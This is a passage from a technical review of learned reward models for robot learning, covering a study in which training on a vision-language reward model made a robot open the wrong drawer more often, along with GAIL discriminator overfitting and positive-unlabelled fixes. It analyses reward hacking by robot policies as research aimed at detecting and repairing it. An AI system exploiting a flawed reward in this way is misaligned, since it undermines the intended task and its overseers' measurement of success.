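Liang and colleagues then used both models to improve the same policy on a physical arm. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, but only to 55% with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. They attribute the gap to false positives, a problem Robometer appeared to have solved. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

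### The right movement on the wrong drawer

A team from Johns Hopkins University and four other institutions re-examined both models in the October 2026 preprint *CriticHack*. In its main task, a simulated robot is instructed to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. The robot succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a wrong-object failure occurs when the robot pulls it more than 20 mm further and fails the requested task. The simulator determines these outcomes from the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

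The robot runs a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. After imitating demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, so it already made this error before any reinforcement learning.

Each training run then lasted 5,040 episodes. At the end of each episode, the policy received a single reward equal to Robometer's predicted probability of success. Control runs used the same starting policy and algorithm but took the reward from the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

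| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, method published by Liang and colleagues | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8-billion version | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Measured task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose in all five runs in the first row, ending 9.2 points higher than in the control runs (95% interval ±3.8 points). Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave a similar result. Because only the reward differed, it must be the cause.

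The method in the second row adds up Robometer's predicted progress until the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes.

The team also ran the policies on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on measured completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% for the starting policy to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with measured completion. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained groups has a wide interval (about 4 to 25 points), but each of the three Robometer policies had more such failures than any of the three trained on measured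 completion.

### Why the overall accuracy looked good

AUROC, the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups, is here the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's episodes was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when the failures were limited to wrong-object failures.

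The two figures fit together because the first is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures, then

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC for separating failures from successes was 0.539 on the wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 on the other 352, in most of which the robot made little progress. The weighted average is $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.85$.

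Because of these weights, the overall AUROC depends little on how well Robometer separates successes from wrong-object failures. It would have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored every success above every wrong-object failure. In the team's second drawer study, which started from a different policy, a random success outscored a random wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring episodes in that study were wrong-object failures.

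The team tested what Robometer was responding to by keeping the recorded videos and changing the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the scores for opened drawers fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake. Both models reward opening a drawer, almost regardless of which drawer the instruction names.

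Robometer made this error even though its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. The program drew each video and instruction from tasks across the whole dataset, so most mismatched pairs presumably differed in scene and action as well as in object. A network can recognize those mismatches without learning to distinguish one drawer from another. *CriticHack* recommends harder training examples, in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

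This is consistent with the correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success. They measured trained policies by success rate, and success rose under both reward models in the drawer task.

### Which outcomes optimisation makes more frequent

Wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes. On the starting policy's episodes, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes.

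The explanation starts from a policy $\pi$ that maximises its expected score minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the score of a whole execution $\tau$. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi/\pi_0)]$, measures how far the new distribution of executions is from the old one. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two are the same. Define a reweighted distribution

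$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. Optimisation therefore multiplies the frequency of every execution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Bakshi and Bose's planner weights its sampled plans in the same way, but their $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ here. In this formula, a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

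The share of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, becomes

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}\;\approx\;p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right)$$

where the approximation holds for large $\beta$, because $e^x\approx1+x$ for small $x$. Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean score exceeds the mean of all the executions it competes with. It doesn't have to outscore success. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures score 0.61 and the average execution scores 0.32, so they grow.

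The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. They are based on a score of 0.64 for every success, 0.61 for every execution that ends with the wrong drawer, and 0.18 for every other failure, with the last value chosen to make the overall mean 0.32. At $\beta=0.5$ the three weights are $e^{1.28}=3.60$, $e^{1.22}=3.39$ and $e^{0.36}=1.43$.

| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
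|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 96% | 4% | 0% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common while there are other failures left to replace. The difference of 0.03 between their scores starts to matter only when those other failures are almost gone, and it takes extreme optimisation to turn that difference into a clear preference for the right drawer.

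Real scores vary among episodes with the same outcome, and strong optimisation favours the behaviour that scores highest. If that behaviour is a wrong-object failure, it displaces successes as well, and the true return falls as it did in earlier experiments. The team produced this case with a form of training that needs less compute, in which the network stayed fixed and the algorithm only chose among 24 noise inputs. In one such run, which optimised Robometer's score, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 episodes and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

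The formula is an approximation for the main drawer runs, because the algorithm limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, and because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. When the team reweighted the 512 recorded episodes to match the score increase from training, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

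### A prediction about stacked cubes

The team tested its explanation by predicting the results of a second task before training on it. The robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a second cube serves as a decoy. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. This policy chose a cube mostly by its position on the table, so a policy that stacks the decoy more often will stack the target less often. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for target stacks and decoy stacks.

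Robometer gave higher scores to stacks built with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With a nearly red decoy in that position and the target in the first, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Training on Robometer's scores was therefore expected to increase wrong-object stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. Training on the true reward eliminated them.

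With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks, and they fell from 18% to 0. The prediction and outcome were the same in a third arrangement, where the target was back in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Success rose to 88% and 84% in these two arrangements, under the same reward model that had badly hurt performance in the other one.

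The swapped arrangement also exposes a weakness in the rule, because its prediction depends on the choice of comparison. Decoy stacks averaged 0.52 there, well above the mean of 0.34 for all executions but below the 0.73 for target stacks. The team compared them with target stacks and correctly predicted that they would disappear. A comparison with all executions, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted growth. Anyone applying the rule must therefore work out which behaviours the policy will exchange for one another.

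### Checking the reward first, and repairing it

The rule can be applied before training the policy. A practitioner can run the starting policy, label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all of them with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the other executions, training on this reward will probably make these failures more frequent.

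In *CriticHack*, the check took between 120 and 512 executions, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can assign them by watching videos of a physical robot. The check also flags a problem on real images: in trials of the starting policy on the Franka arm, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34), and the average over all trials was 0.10.

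The check gave the right answer in all nine of the preprint's studies, in seven of them before training. The studies share two tasks and two reward models, so they are far from independent. The check also finds only failures that someone has labelled. It would have missed a policy that opens the right drawer by tearing off the handle, unless that behaviour had its own category.

If the check detects a problem, weaker optimisation only slows the growth. Comparing scores across instructions doesn't help either. Subtracting Robometer's score under "open the top drawer" from its score under the requested instruction ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

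Changing the images did work. After each episode, the program restores the recorded state of the simulation, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and re-renders the camera images for Robometer to score. If the arm pulled the upper drawer instead of the middle one, for example, the new images show the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer in its starting position. On the starting policy's episodes, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

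Training on these scores raised the policies' success by 14.1 points and their wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with measured completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to 0 and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the images again without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

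A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training under this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore a past state and move single objects, and a list of the objects that each instruction names. A policy can train this way in simulation and then run on a robot, as in the Franka trials, but a policy that learns on the robot itself would need another model to edit its images, for example to put the upper drawer back in a photograph.

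The evidence for this is narrow. The main experiments cover two simulated tasks with one to eight runs per reward, and the robot trials cover only the drawer. Both tasks depend on position words or similar colours, which vision-language models are known to confuse, and a partly open upper drawer presumably makes the mistake more likely. The team also tried the form of training that needs fewer resources, using Robometer and another visual reward, and wrong-object failures rose reliably in 11 of 29 settings. It is unknown how common the problem is in ordinary household or factory tasks.

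### Whether these errors are reward delusions

A reward delusion, as defined earlier, is a large overestimate in states that a policy can reach and comes to seek. These states need not be unusual. The wrong-drawer failure meets all three conditions, although Robometer scores a whole video together with an instruction rather than a single state. On a scale where failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, Robometer overestimates the average wrong-object failure by 0.61. The policy reached these states before any reinforcement learning, and training on Robometer led to them more often than training on the true reward did.

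Robometer's error has a different cause from the error with the hidden blocks. Labelled images of a covered tray could have corrected the earlier error, but Robometer's score fails to reflect a distinction that is visible in the image and stated in the instruction. More videos of robots opening the requested drawer would not correct this, because the distinction never affects the correct score in those videos. Nobody has measured how close the drawer images are to Robometer's training data, so they are familiar only in the sense that an imitating policy produces them.

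Tien and colleagues learned rewards from preferences between trajectories of equal length, which don't fix a zero point. Adding the same constant to every predicted reward changes none of the predicted preferences, so a single prediction can't be judged too high on its own. One can still shift and rescale the learned return so that it is correct for the policy trained on the true reward. On any such scale, the returns of the spinning arm and the spoon behind the head are overestimated, because their learned return is higher than that policy's while their true return is lower. Training on the learned reward led policies to both behaviours.

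Whether the drawer case is also reward hacking depends on the definition. If the starting policy is the base policy, the case isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the true return, measured by success, went up. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the two rewards are a hackable pair, because the policies trained on Robometer got higher Robometer scores but succeeded less often than those trained on measured completion, over eight runs each.

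Both verdicts assume that opening the wrong drawer is no worse than any other failure. If a success is worth 1, opening the wrong drawer is worth $-c$ and any other failure is worth 0, training on Robometer changed the average outcome by $0.102 - 0.109c$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds about 0.94. So if opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, training made the policy slightly worse even though its success rate rose by more than half.

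## Rejecting good behaviour, and learning from unlabelled experience

The robots that opened the wrong drawer got too much reward. A reward model can also score a correct execution as a failure, in which case training does little to reinforce it. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is prone to this error because it treats everything the learning robot does as a bad example, including its successes.

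### How GAIL comes to reject success

GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D(s))$, where the discriminator $D$ learns alongside the policy. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes an off-policy version that keeps the robot's experience in a replay buffer and updates the discriminator before the policy.

To update the discriminator, the program draws one batch of the expert's states and one of the robot's, and changes the network's parameters to increase

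$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log(1-D(s))]$$

The first term rises as $D$ approaches 1 on the expert's states, and the second rises as $D$ approaches 0 on the robot's. Let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ be the shares of the expert's and the robot's data at state $s$. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(s)=\frac{d_E(s)}{d_E(s)+d_\pi(s)}$$

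$D^*$ is 1 for a state that only the expert visits and 0 for a state that only the policy visits. Once the policy visits every state as often as the expert does, which is the goal of training, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere, and every state earns the same reward of $\log 2\approx0.69$. Ho and Ermon proved that, apart from an optional bonus for randomness, their objective minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the expert's visits and the policy's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated bodies. The discriminators in those experiments used compact measurements of the body and its actions.

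Camera images contain far more detail, and much of it has nothing to do with the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains that the discriminator can at first recognise a robot arm's images by its failure to lift anything. As the arm learns to lift, that difference disappears, and the discriminator can tell its images from the demonstrations only by details such as the overall brightness or the starting position of an unrelated block. The policy often cannot change these details, so it cannot earn the reward that depends on them.

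In the extreme case, the network memorises the demonstrations and gives everything else a value near 0. If $D$ is 0.01 for every image from the robot, a perfect lift and a dropped banana both get a reward of 0.01. The problem is the lost difference between success and failure, not the low values, since dividing all rewards by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The same problem arises when a difference remains but irrelevant details outweigh it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then settle in a part of the state space that contains no meaningful behaviour.

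Żołna and colleagues tested GAIL on four simulated manipulation tasks. Plain GAIL failed even though the scenes were fully controlled and had no misleading details planted in them. Their method, TRAIL, used the same learner and reached expert level on all four tasks. TRAIL collects images that cannot show any progress on the task, such as the first frames of each episode. Whenever the discriminator classifies these images as expert or robot with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses its objective on them, so that it unlearns whatever detail it was using. TRAIL also cuts the robot's episodes short, so that few successes are included among the examples treated as negative.

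A reward delusion draws the policy towards it, whereas this underestimate leaves the policy without direction. Updating the reward model can remove a delusion, but repeatedly updating GAIL's discriminator against an improving policy causes the underestimate.

### Estimating the error on failures nobody has labelled

Xu and Denil trace GAIL's problem to its labels. Demonstrations are known successes, but nobody has labelled the robot's own episodes as successes or failures. Xu and Denil therefore treat these episodes as an unlabelled mixture of both and train the discriminator by positive-unlabelled (PU) learning.

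Call the known positives $P$, the unlabelled states $U$ and the unidentified negatives $N$. Write $R^1(P)$ for the classifier's average loss on the positives when it should answer 1, and $R^0$ for its average loss on a set of states when it should answer 0. With the logistic loss, a state costs $-\log D(s)$ in the first case and $-\log(1-D(s))$ in the second. If the failures had labels, the program would minimise

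$$\eta R^1(P)+(1-\eta)R^0(N)$$

where the class prior $\eta$ is the share of positives in the mixture. The second term seems to require labelled failures. But the loss on the mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its two parts:

$$R^0(U)=\eta R^0(P)+(1-\eta)R^0(N)$$

Moving one term to the other side gives the missing quantity from data that the program does have:

$$(1-\eta)R^0(N)=R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)$$

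The PU risk is therefore $\eta R^1(P)+R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)$. The derivation assumes that the positives in the unlabelled data have the same distribution as the known positives. This assumption fails when a robot succeeds in a different way from the expert.

Suppose $\eta=0.5$, and that treating every state as a negative gives an average loss of 0.40 on the unlabelled states and 0.60 on the positives. The true-negative term is then $0.40-0.5\times0.60=0.10$. Failures make up half of the unlabelled states, so the average loss per failure is $0.10/0.5=0.20$.

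If the losses are instead 0.70 and 2.0, the same formula gives $0.70-0.5\times2.0=-0.30$. That is impossible, because the logistic loss is never negative.

One cause is memorisation. With a class prior of 0.5, if the network scored the robot's successes like the demonstrations, those successes alone would contribute $0.5\times2.0=1.0$ to the unlabelled loss. The whole unlabelled loss is only 0.70, so under that prior the network must be scoring the robot's successes lower than the demonstrations. A wrong class prior can produce the same numbers. If only 35% of the mixture are successes, a network that scores them like the demonstrations and makes no error on failures also has an unlabelled loss of $0.35\times2.0=0.70$.

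Without a correction, training encourages the first kind of error. The term $-\eta R^0(P)$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches 1 on the known positives, so a flexible network can keep lowering its training risk by memorising them. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* by training a network on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Its estimated risk on the training data fell below zero while its errors on test data grew.

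Their remedy puts a floor under the impossible term:

$$\tilde R=\eta R^1(P)+\max\big(-\beta,\;R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)\big)$$

The tolerance $\beta\ge0$ allows for chance variation in small batches. When the term is above the floor, the program takes an ordinary training step. When it is below, the program takes a step that raises the term by raising $D$ on the unlabelled states and lowering it on the known positives. With $\beta=0$, the value 0.10 leads to an ordinary step and −0.30 triggers the correction. In the digit experiment, the corrected method finished with the lowest test risk.

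Kiryo and colleagues also gave their method wrong class priors, between 80% and 120% of the true value. On one dataset the true value worked best, and underestimating it hurt more than overestimating it. On the other three, a value 10% or 20% too high did best. They suggest that a higher prior helps because it moves training further from the uncorrected version. But these datasets were fixed during training, whereas a robot's experience changes as its policy learns.

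### A success classifier for imitation

For imitation, Xu and Denil use the expert's states as the positives and the replay buffer as the mixture. Their method, nn-PUGAIL, keeps GAIL's reward formula and trains the discriminator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)]+\min\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{\eta},\;\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\log(1-D(s))]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s))]\Big)$$

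This formula is from the conference paper. The first preprint by Xu and Denil swaps the expert and robot terms in the second part, so the preprint's version is the wrong one to implement.

They compared four discriminators on the walker, lifting and stacking tasks described earlier, with five trials each: the original GAIL, GAIL with the same image augmentation as the supervised reward model, and PU learning with and without the correction.

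All four came close to the expert on the walker. In lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the beginning and its policy learned nothing useful. Augmentation made GAIL work, but nn-PUGAIL learned much faster and came close to the expert at its peak. In stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit at about 10 million environment steps. nn-PUGAIL fell short of the best possible performance in stacking but peaked much higher than GAIL.

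During training, Xu and Denil tested the GAIL and nn-PUGAIL discriminators on lifting demonstrations and failures that neither had trained on. Both classified the failures correctly. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones, a clear sign of memorisation. nn-PUGAIL's discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, old and new. This is good evidence that nn-PUGAIL reduces overfitting, because the test data had known labels and did not change.

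The same discriminator also accepted a growing share of the robot's own states, ending near the assumed prior of 0.5. Xu and Denil count this as a correct estimate, but it is weaker evidence because they describe the PU objective in their preprint as encouraging some proportion of the unlabelled data to count as positive. A share close to $\eta$ may just reflect the chosen $\eta$.

Xu and Denil acknowledge in their conference paper that nn-PUGAIL does not entirely eliminate overfitting. On both manipulation tasks, its performance tends to level off and eventually decline. In the preprint they claimed an advantage over GAIL "at convergence" in lifting, but in the conference paper they claim it for peak performance. They suspect that the correction works less well here than in Kiryo and colleagues' tests because the data keep changing and several components learn at once.

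A calculation shows how a fixed prior could contribute. Without the correction, the ideal PU discriminator is

$$D^*_{PU}(s)=\eta\,\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}$$

wherever this is below 1. Where the ratio would exceed 1, training pushes $D$ towards 1. Suppose that a share $q$ of the robot's states come from successes that look just like the expert's, and that the expert never visits the rest. The ideal discriminators then give the following values to the successful states.

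| Share of successes $q$ | GAIL | PU with $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With PU learning, the discriminator can classify success with certainty as long as the prior matches the true share of successes in the policy's experience. As the policy improves further, the discriminator's output for success falls, and for a perfect policy it is the same as GAIL's. At that point the discriminator can again lower its loss only by using irrelevant details. PU learning would therefore delay overfitting but not prevent it, which fits the late decline, although Xu and Denil did not test this explanation.

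The formula also explains the results with other priors. In lifting, Xu and Denil found that a low $\eta$ made the discriminator classify everything as failure and a high $\eta$ made it classify everything as success. At 0.5 it sorted both test sets correctly, and the policy performed best. If half of the robot's states are successes and $\eta$ is only 0.1, the ideal value for a success is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. If $\eta$ is far too high, the estimated loss on failures becomes negative even without memorisation, and the correction then raises the scores of the robot's states, including failures.

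### A gate on predicted rewards

Xu and Denil use the same mathematics against reward delusions. Here a discriminator judges whether the prediction of the frozen reward model $r_\phi$ is reliable in the current state, and the policy receives

$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases}r_\phi(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A positive state is now one where the reward model is reliable, whether or not the robot is succeeding. All annotated states count as positives, even those from the expert's first random movements. The robot's replay buffer is again the unlabelled mixture, since the robot may be inside the covered region or far outside it. The discriminator keeps learning while the policy trains.

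They tried three versions of the gate: one that treats all the robot's states as negatives (PNRL), a PU gate without the correction (PURL) and a PU gate with it (nn-PURL). All three did well on the walker, where reward delusion had affected the plain reward model and the ensemble.

In lifting, only nn-PURL matched policies trained on the true reward. The other methods performed about equally, apparently including the uncorrected PU gate. PNRL improved at first and then gradually declined, which Xu and Denil attribute to overfitting. In stacking, PNRL and nn-PURL made similar progress early on, but PNRL then levelled off and deteriorated while nn-PURL reached optimal performance.

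PNRL is the version mentioned earlier whose predictions in lifting were far too low, while the ungated model's were far too high. With $\eta=0.5$, nn-PURL had the smallest errors and the best policy of all the settings.

The frozen model still makes its old mistakes, but the gate withholds the reward for them. In Xu and Denil's examples, the reward drops to zero once the walker stops moving. It also drops as soon as the gripper leaves the cameras' view, and when the arm hides the blocks.

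The walker's success is surprising, because the pose it holds is common in recordings of walking and should look familiar. A possible explanation, based on the ideal discriminator, is that a policy that exploits a delusion produces the data that close the gate. With $\eta=0.5$ and no correction, the ideal discriminator exceeds 0.5 exactly where a state makes up a larger share of the annotated data than of the replay buffer. A walker that holds one pose keeps adding it to the buffer until the pose's share there exceeds its share in the annotated data, and the gate closes.

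The same mechanism can penalise success. Suppose that holding the banana aloft accounts for 20% of the annotated states. Once a good policy has filled more than 20% of the buffer with such states, the ideal gate closes on them too. With $\eta=0.7$, the threshold is 28%.

An ideal PNRL gate opens at exactly the same states as the uncorrected PU gate with $\eta=0.5$, because $d/(d+d_\pi)$ exceeds 0.5 only when $d > d_\pi$, which is also the PU gate's condition. Here $d$ is a state's share of the annotated data. In this ideal case, treating the robot's data as unlabelled instead of negative does not change the gate, so the advantage of nn-PURL must come from the correction or from how networks behave with limited data. The lifting results fit this account, since only the corrected version stood out.

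Another test changed the distractor objects between data collection and policy training. The annotated lifting data and demonstrations contained 5 cm cubes, while the policy trained among 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks. A discriminator could therefore recognise and reject every image from the policy's training by the blocks alone. In both imitation and gating, corrected PU learning outperformed the positive-negative version, and nn-PURL stayed close to optimal.

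This is encouraging because scenes also change around physical robots, but the result covers only one task and one change of shape. It also means nn-PURL does not strictly detect the region covered by the annotated data, since none of the robot's images had an exact counterpart there. The gate accepted a change that happened to be harmless, but nothing in the objective ensures that it will reject one that makes the reward prediction wrong.

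### What the gate takes for granted

Zero is a suitable penalty only if no ordinary state earns less. Xu and Denil state this condition, and their manipulation tasks meet it because the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many control tasks instead give negative rewards, such as −1 per step until the robot succeeds. A closed gate would then turn −1 into 0, creating a new delusion in which the policy could avoid negative rewards by staying in unfamiliar states. Shifting all rewards so that the lowest possible one is zero avoids this problem in episodes of fixed length. If an episode can end early, the shift changes the task, because it adds reward for every extra step.

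The class prior $\eta$ is harder to fix. Xu and Denil acknowledge that it should rise as the policy improves, and they write in the preprint that using a constant value is "not a strictly correct thing to do". They chose the values by hyperparameter search.

| Task | Prior for imitation (nn-PUGAIL) | Prior for the gate (nn-PURL) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Lifting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stacking | 0.7 | 0.7 |

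The tolerance $\beta$ was 0 except for the stacking gate, where it was 0.7. On the walker, imitation came close to the expert with a prior of 0.25, although far more than a quarter of the robot's recent states must have been good by then. The values seem more like settings that happen to work than estimates of the real share of good states.

Both versions of the paper say that the method needs no additional assumptions, but the value of $\eta$ is an additional assumption. If the search for $\eta$ compares the true returns of trained policies, it also uses the true reward that the method is meant to replace. On a physical robot, each candidate value would require another training run and someone to judge the result. The preprint suggests a schedule for $\eta$ or a running estimate from the data, and the conference paper leaves the choice to future work.

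A safer source of information may be failures that somebody has already identified, such as the deliberate ones that roboticists record for success classifiers. The preprint derives a risk that combines positives, known negatives and unlabelled data:

$$R^1(U)+R^0(U)-\eta R^0(P)-(1-\eta)R^1(N)$$

It still needs the class prior, and Xu and Denil did not test it.

The gate also assumes that the reward model is right wherever it has annotated data. Xu and Denil argue that monitoring the training error can check this, but a low training error shows only that the model reproduces its labels. If human judges have labelled a hovering gripper as a grasp, the gate will classify those images as reliable and pass on the false reward. The gate also does not directly protect against errors on familiar behaviour, such as opening the wrong drawer, unless the policy repeats that behaviour often enough to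 change its share of the buffer.

The gate can reject a correct prediction when the policy reaches states unlike those in the annotated data. Suppose that every annotated trajectory grasps the banana from above and the policy discovers a faster grasp from the side. The reward model may well predict success when the banana is lifted, but if the discriminator classifies the arm's position as unfamiliar, the reward is zero. The policy then loses the faster grasp before it can refine it. This does little harm when the data already contain near-optimal behaviour, as in these experiments, where the annotated trajectories included those of a converged expert. With mediocre data, a strict gate could keep the policy from performing better than its examples.

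### Learning from a fixed store of experience

Some of these difficulties shrink when the robot collects no new data. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied PU learning to recorded episodes, of which a few were known demonstrations and the rest were of unknown quality. The method, ORIL, trains a reward model on both sets, uses it to label all the recordings and then learns a policy from them. The share of successes is still unknown, but it stays constant during training.

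The policy learner imitates a recorded action only if the critic gives it a higher value than the action the current policy would take. The policy therefore learns from actions that a robot has taken, and has fewer opportunities to exploit errors in the reward than a policy that explores freely.

ORIL uses PU learning without the non-negative correction and sets the prior $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout. To limit memorisation, it augments the images and trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes. Each of its four manipulation tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the episodes succeeded, so a prior of 0.5 was probably too high for at least some tasks.

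The table gives the mean return over three runs on two of those tasks. Sliding and stacking used the same type of simulated arm as Xu and Denil's experiments.

| Source of the policy | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitating all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, augmentation and data split only | 173 | 232 |
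| The same plus TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| The same plus PU learning (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows the results for a discriminator that has completely memorised the demonstrations. It gives no reward to any success in the unlabelled data, and on the sliding task the policy gets less than a fifth of the return possible with the true reward. ORIL recovers much of that loss. PU learning accounts for 41 points of the gain on the sliding task and 25 on the stacking task, and the rest comes from training a regularised reward model at all. TRAIL did about as well as ORIL on one task and much worse on the other, so these results don't favour PU learning on every task.

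Żołna and colleagues also doubled the size of four datasets from the DeepMind Control Suite by adding episodes from poor policies, which lowered the share of good behaviour while $\eta$ stayed at 0.5. ORIL's score barely changed on a walking task, from 829 to 836, and rose by 10% on a finger-turning task. It fell by 13% on a fish-swimming task and by 27% on a humanoid-running task. Imitating all episodes gave worse results than before on every task. ORIL therefore tolerates some error in the prior, but the effect depends on the task, and the added episodes changed more about the datasets than the share of successes.

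### Current methods

Some researchers still treat unconfirmed experience as negative, as in *EvoHIL*'s success classifier. Others use PU learning, though not always to produce a reward. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative version with recorded data, for policies that must reach whichever goal state they are given. Its reason, also given by Xu and Denil, is that counting all unlabelled examples as negatives wrongly penalises the positives among them.

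*Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations and needs neither labelled nor artificial failures. A network predicts how a compact representation of the scene should change next if the task is going well, and the reward measures how closely the observed change matches that prediction in direction and size. Because the method doesn't train a classifier to tell the robot from the expert, it avoids the problem of such a classifier relying on irrelevant differences as the policy improves. A successful movement unlike any demonstration could still score badly, because the network learned its predictions from the demonstrations.

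*RARM* (2026) is more like the gate. It compares five-frame clips of the robot's recent behaviour with a single reference demonstration, estimates how far the robot has advanced along it, and rewards only forward progress that the model is confident about. It trains on ordinary unlabelled video, so there is no class prior to choose. But the model estimates its own confidence, so reward delusion is still possible when it is confidently wrong about the robot's progress. A robot that finds a better route than the reference may also get no reward for it, as with a closed gate.

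## Ensembles, new labels and limits on the policy

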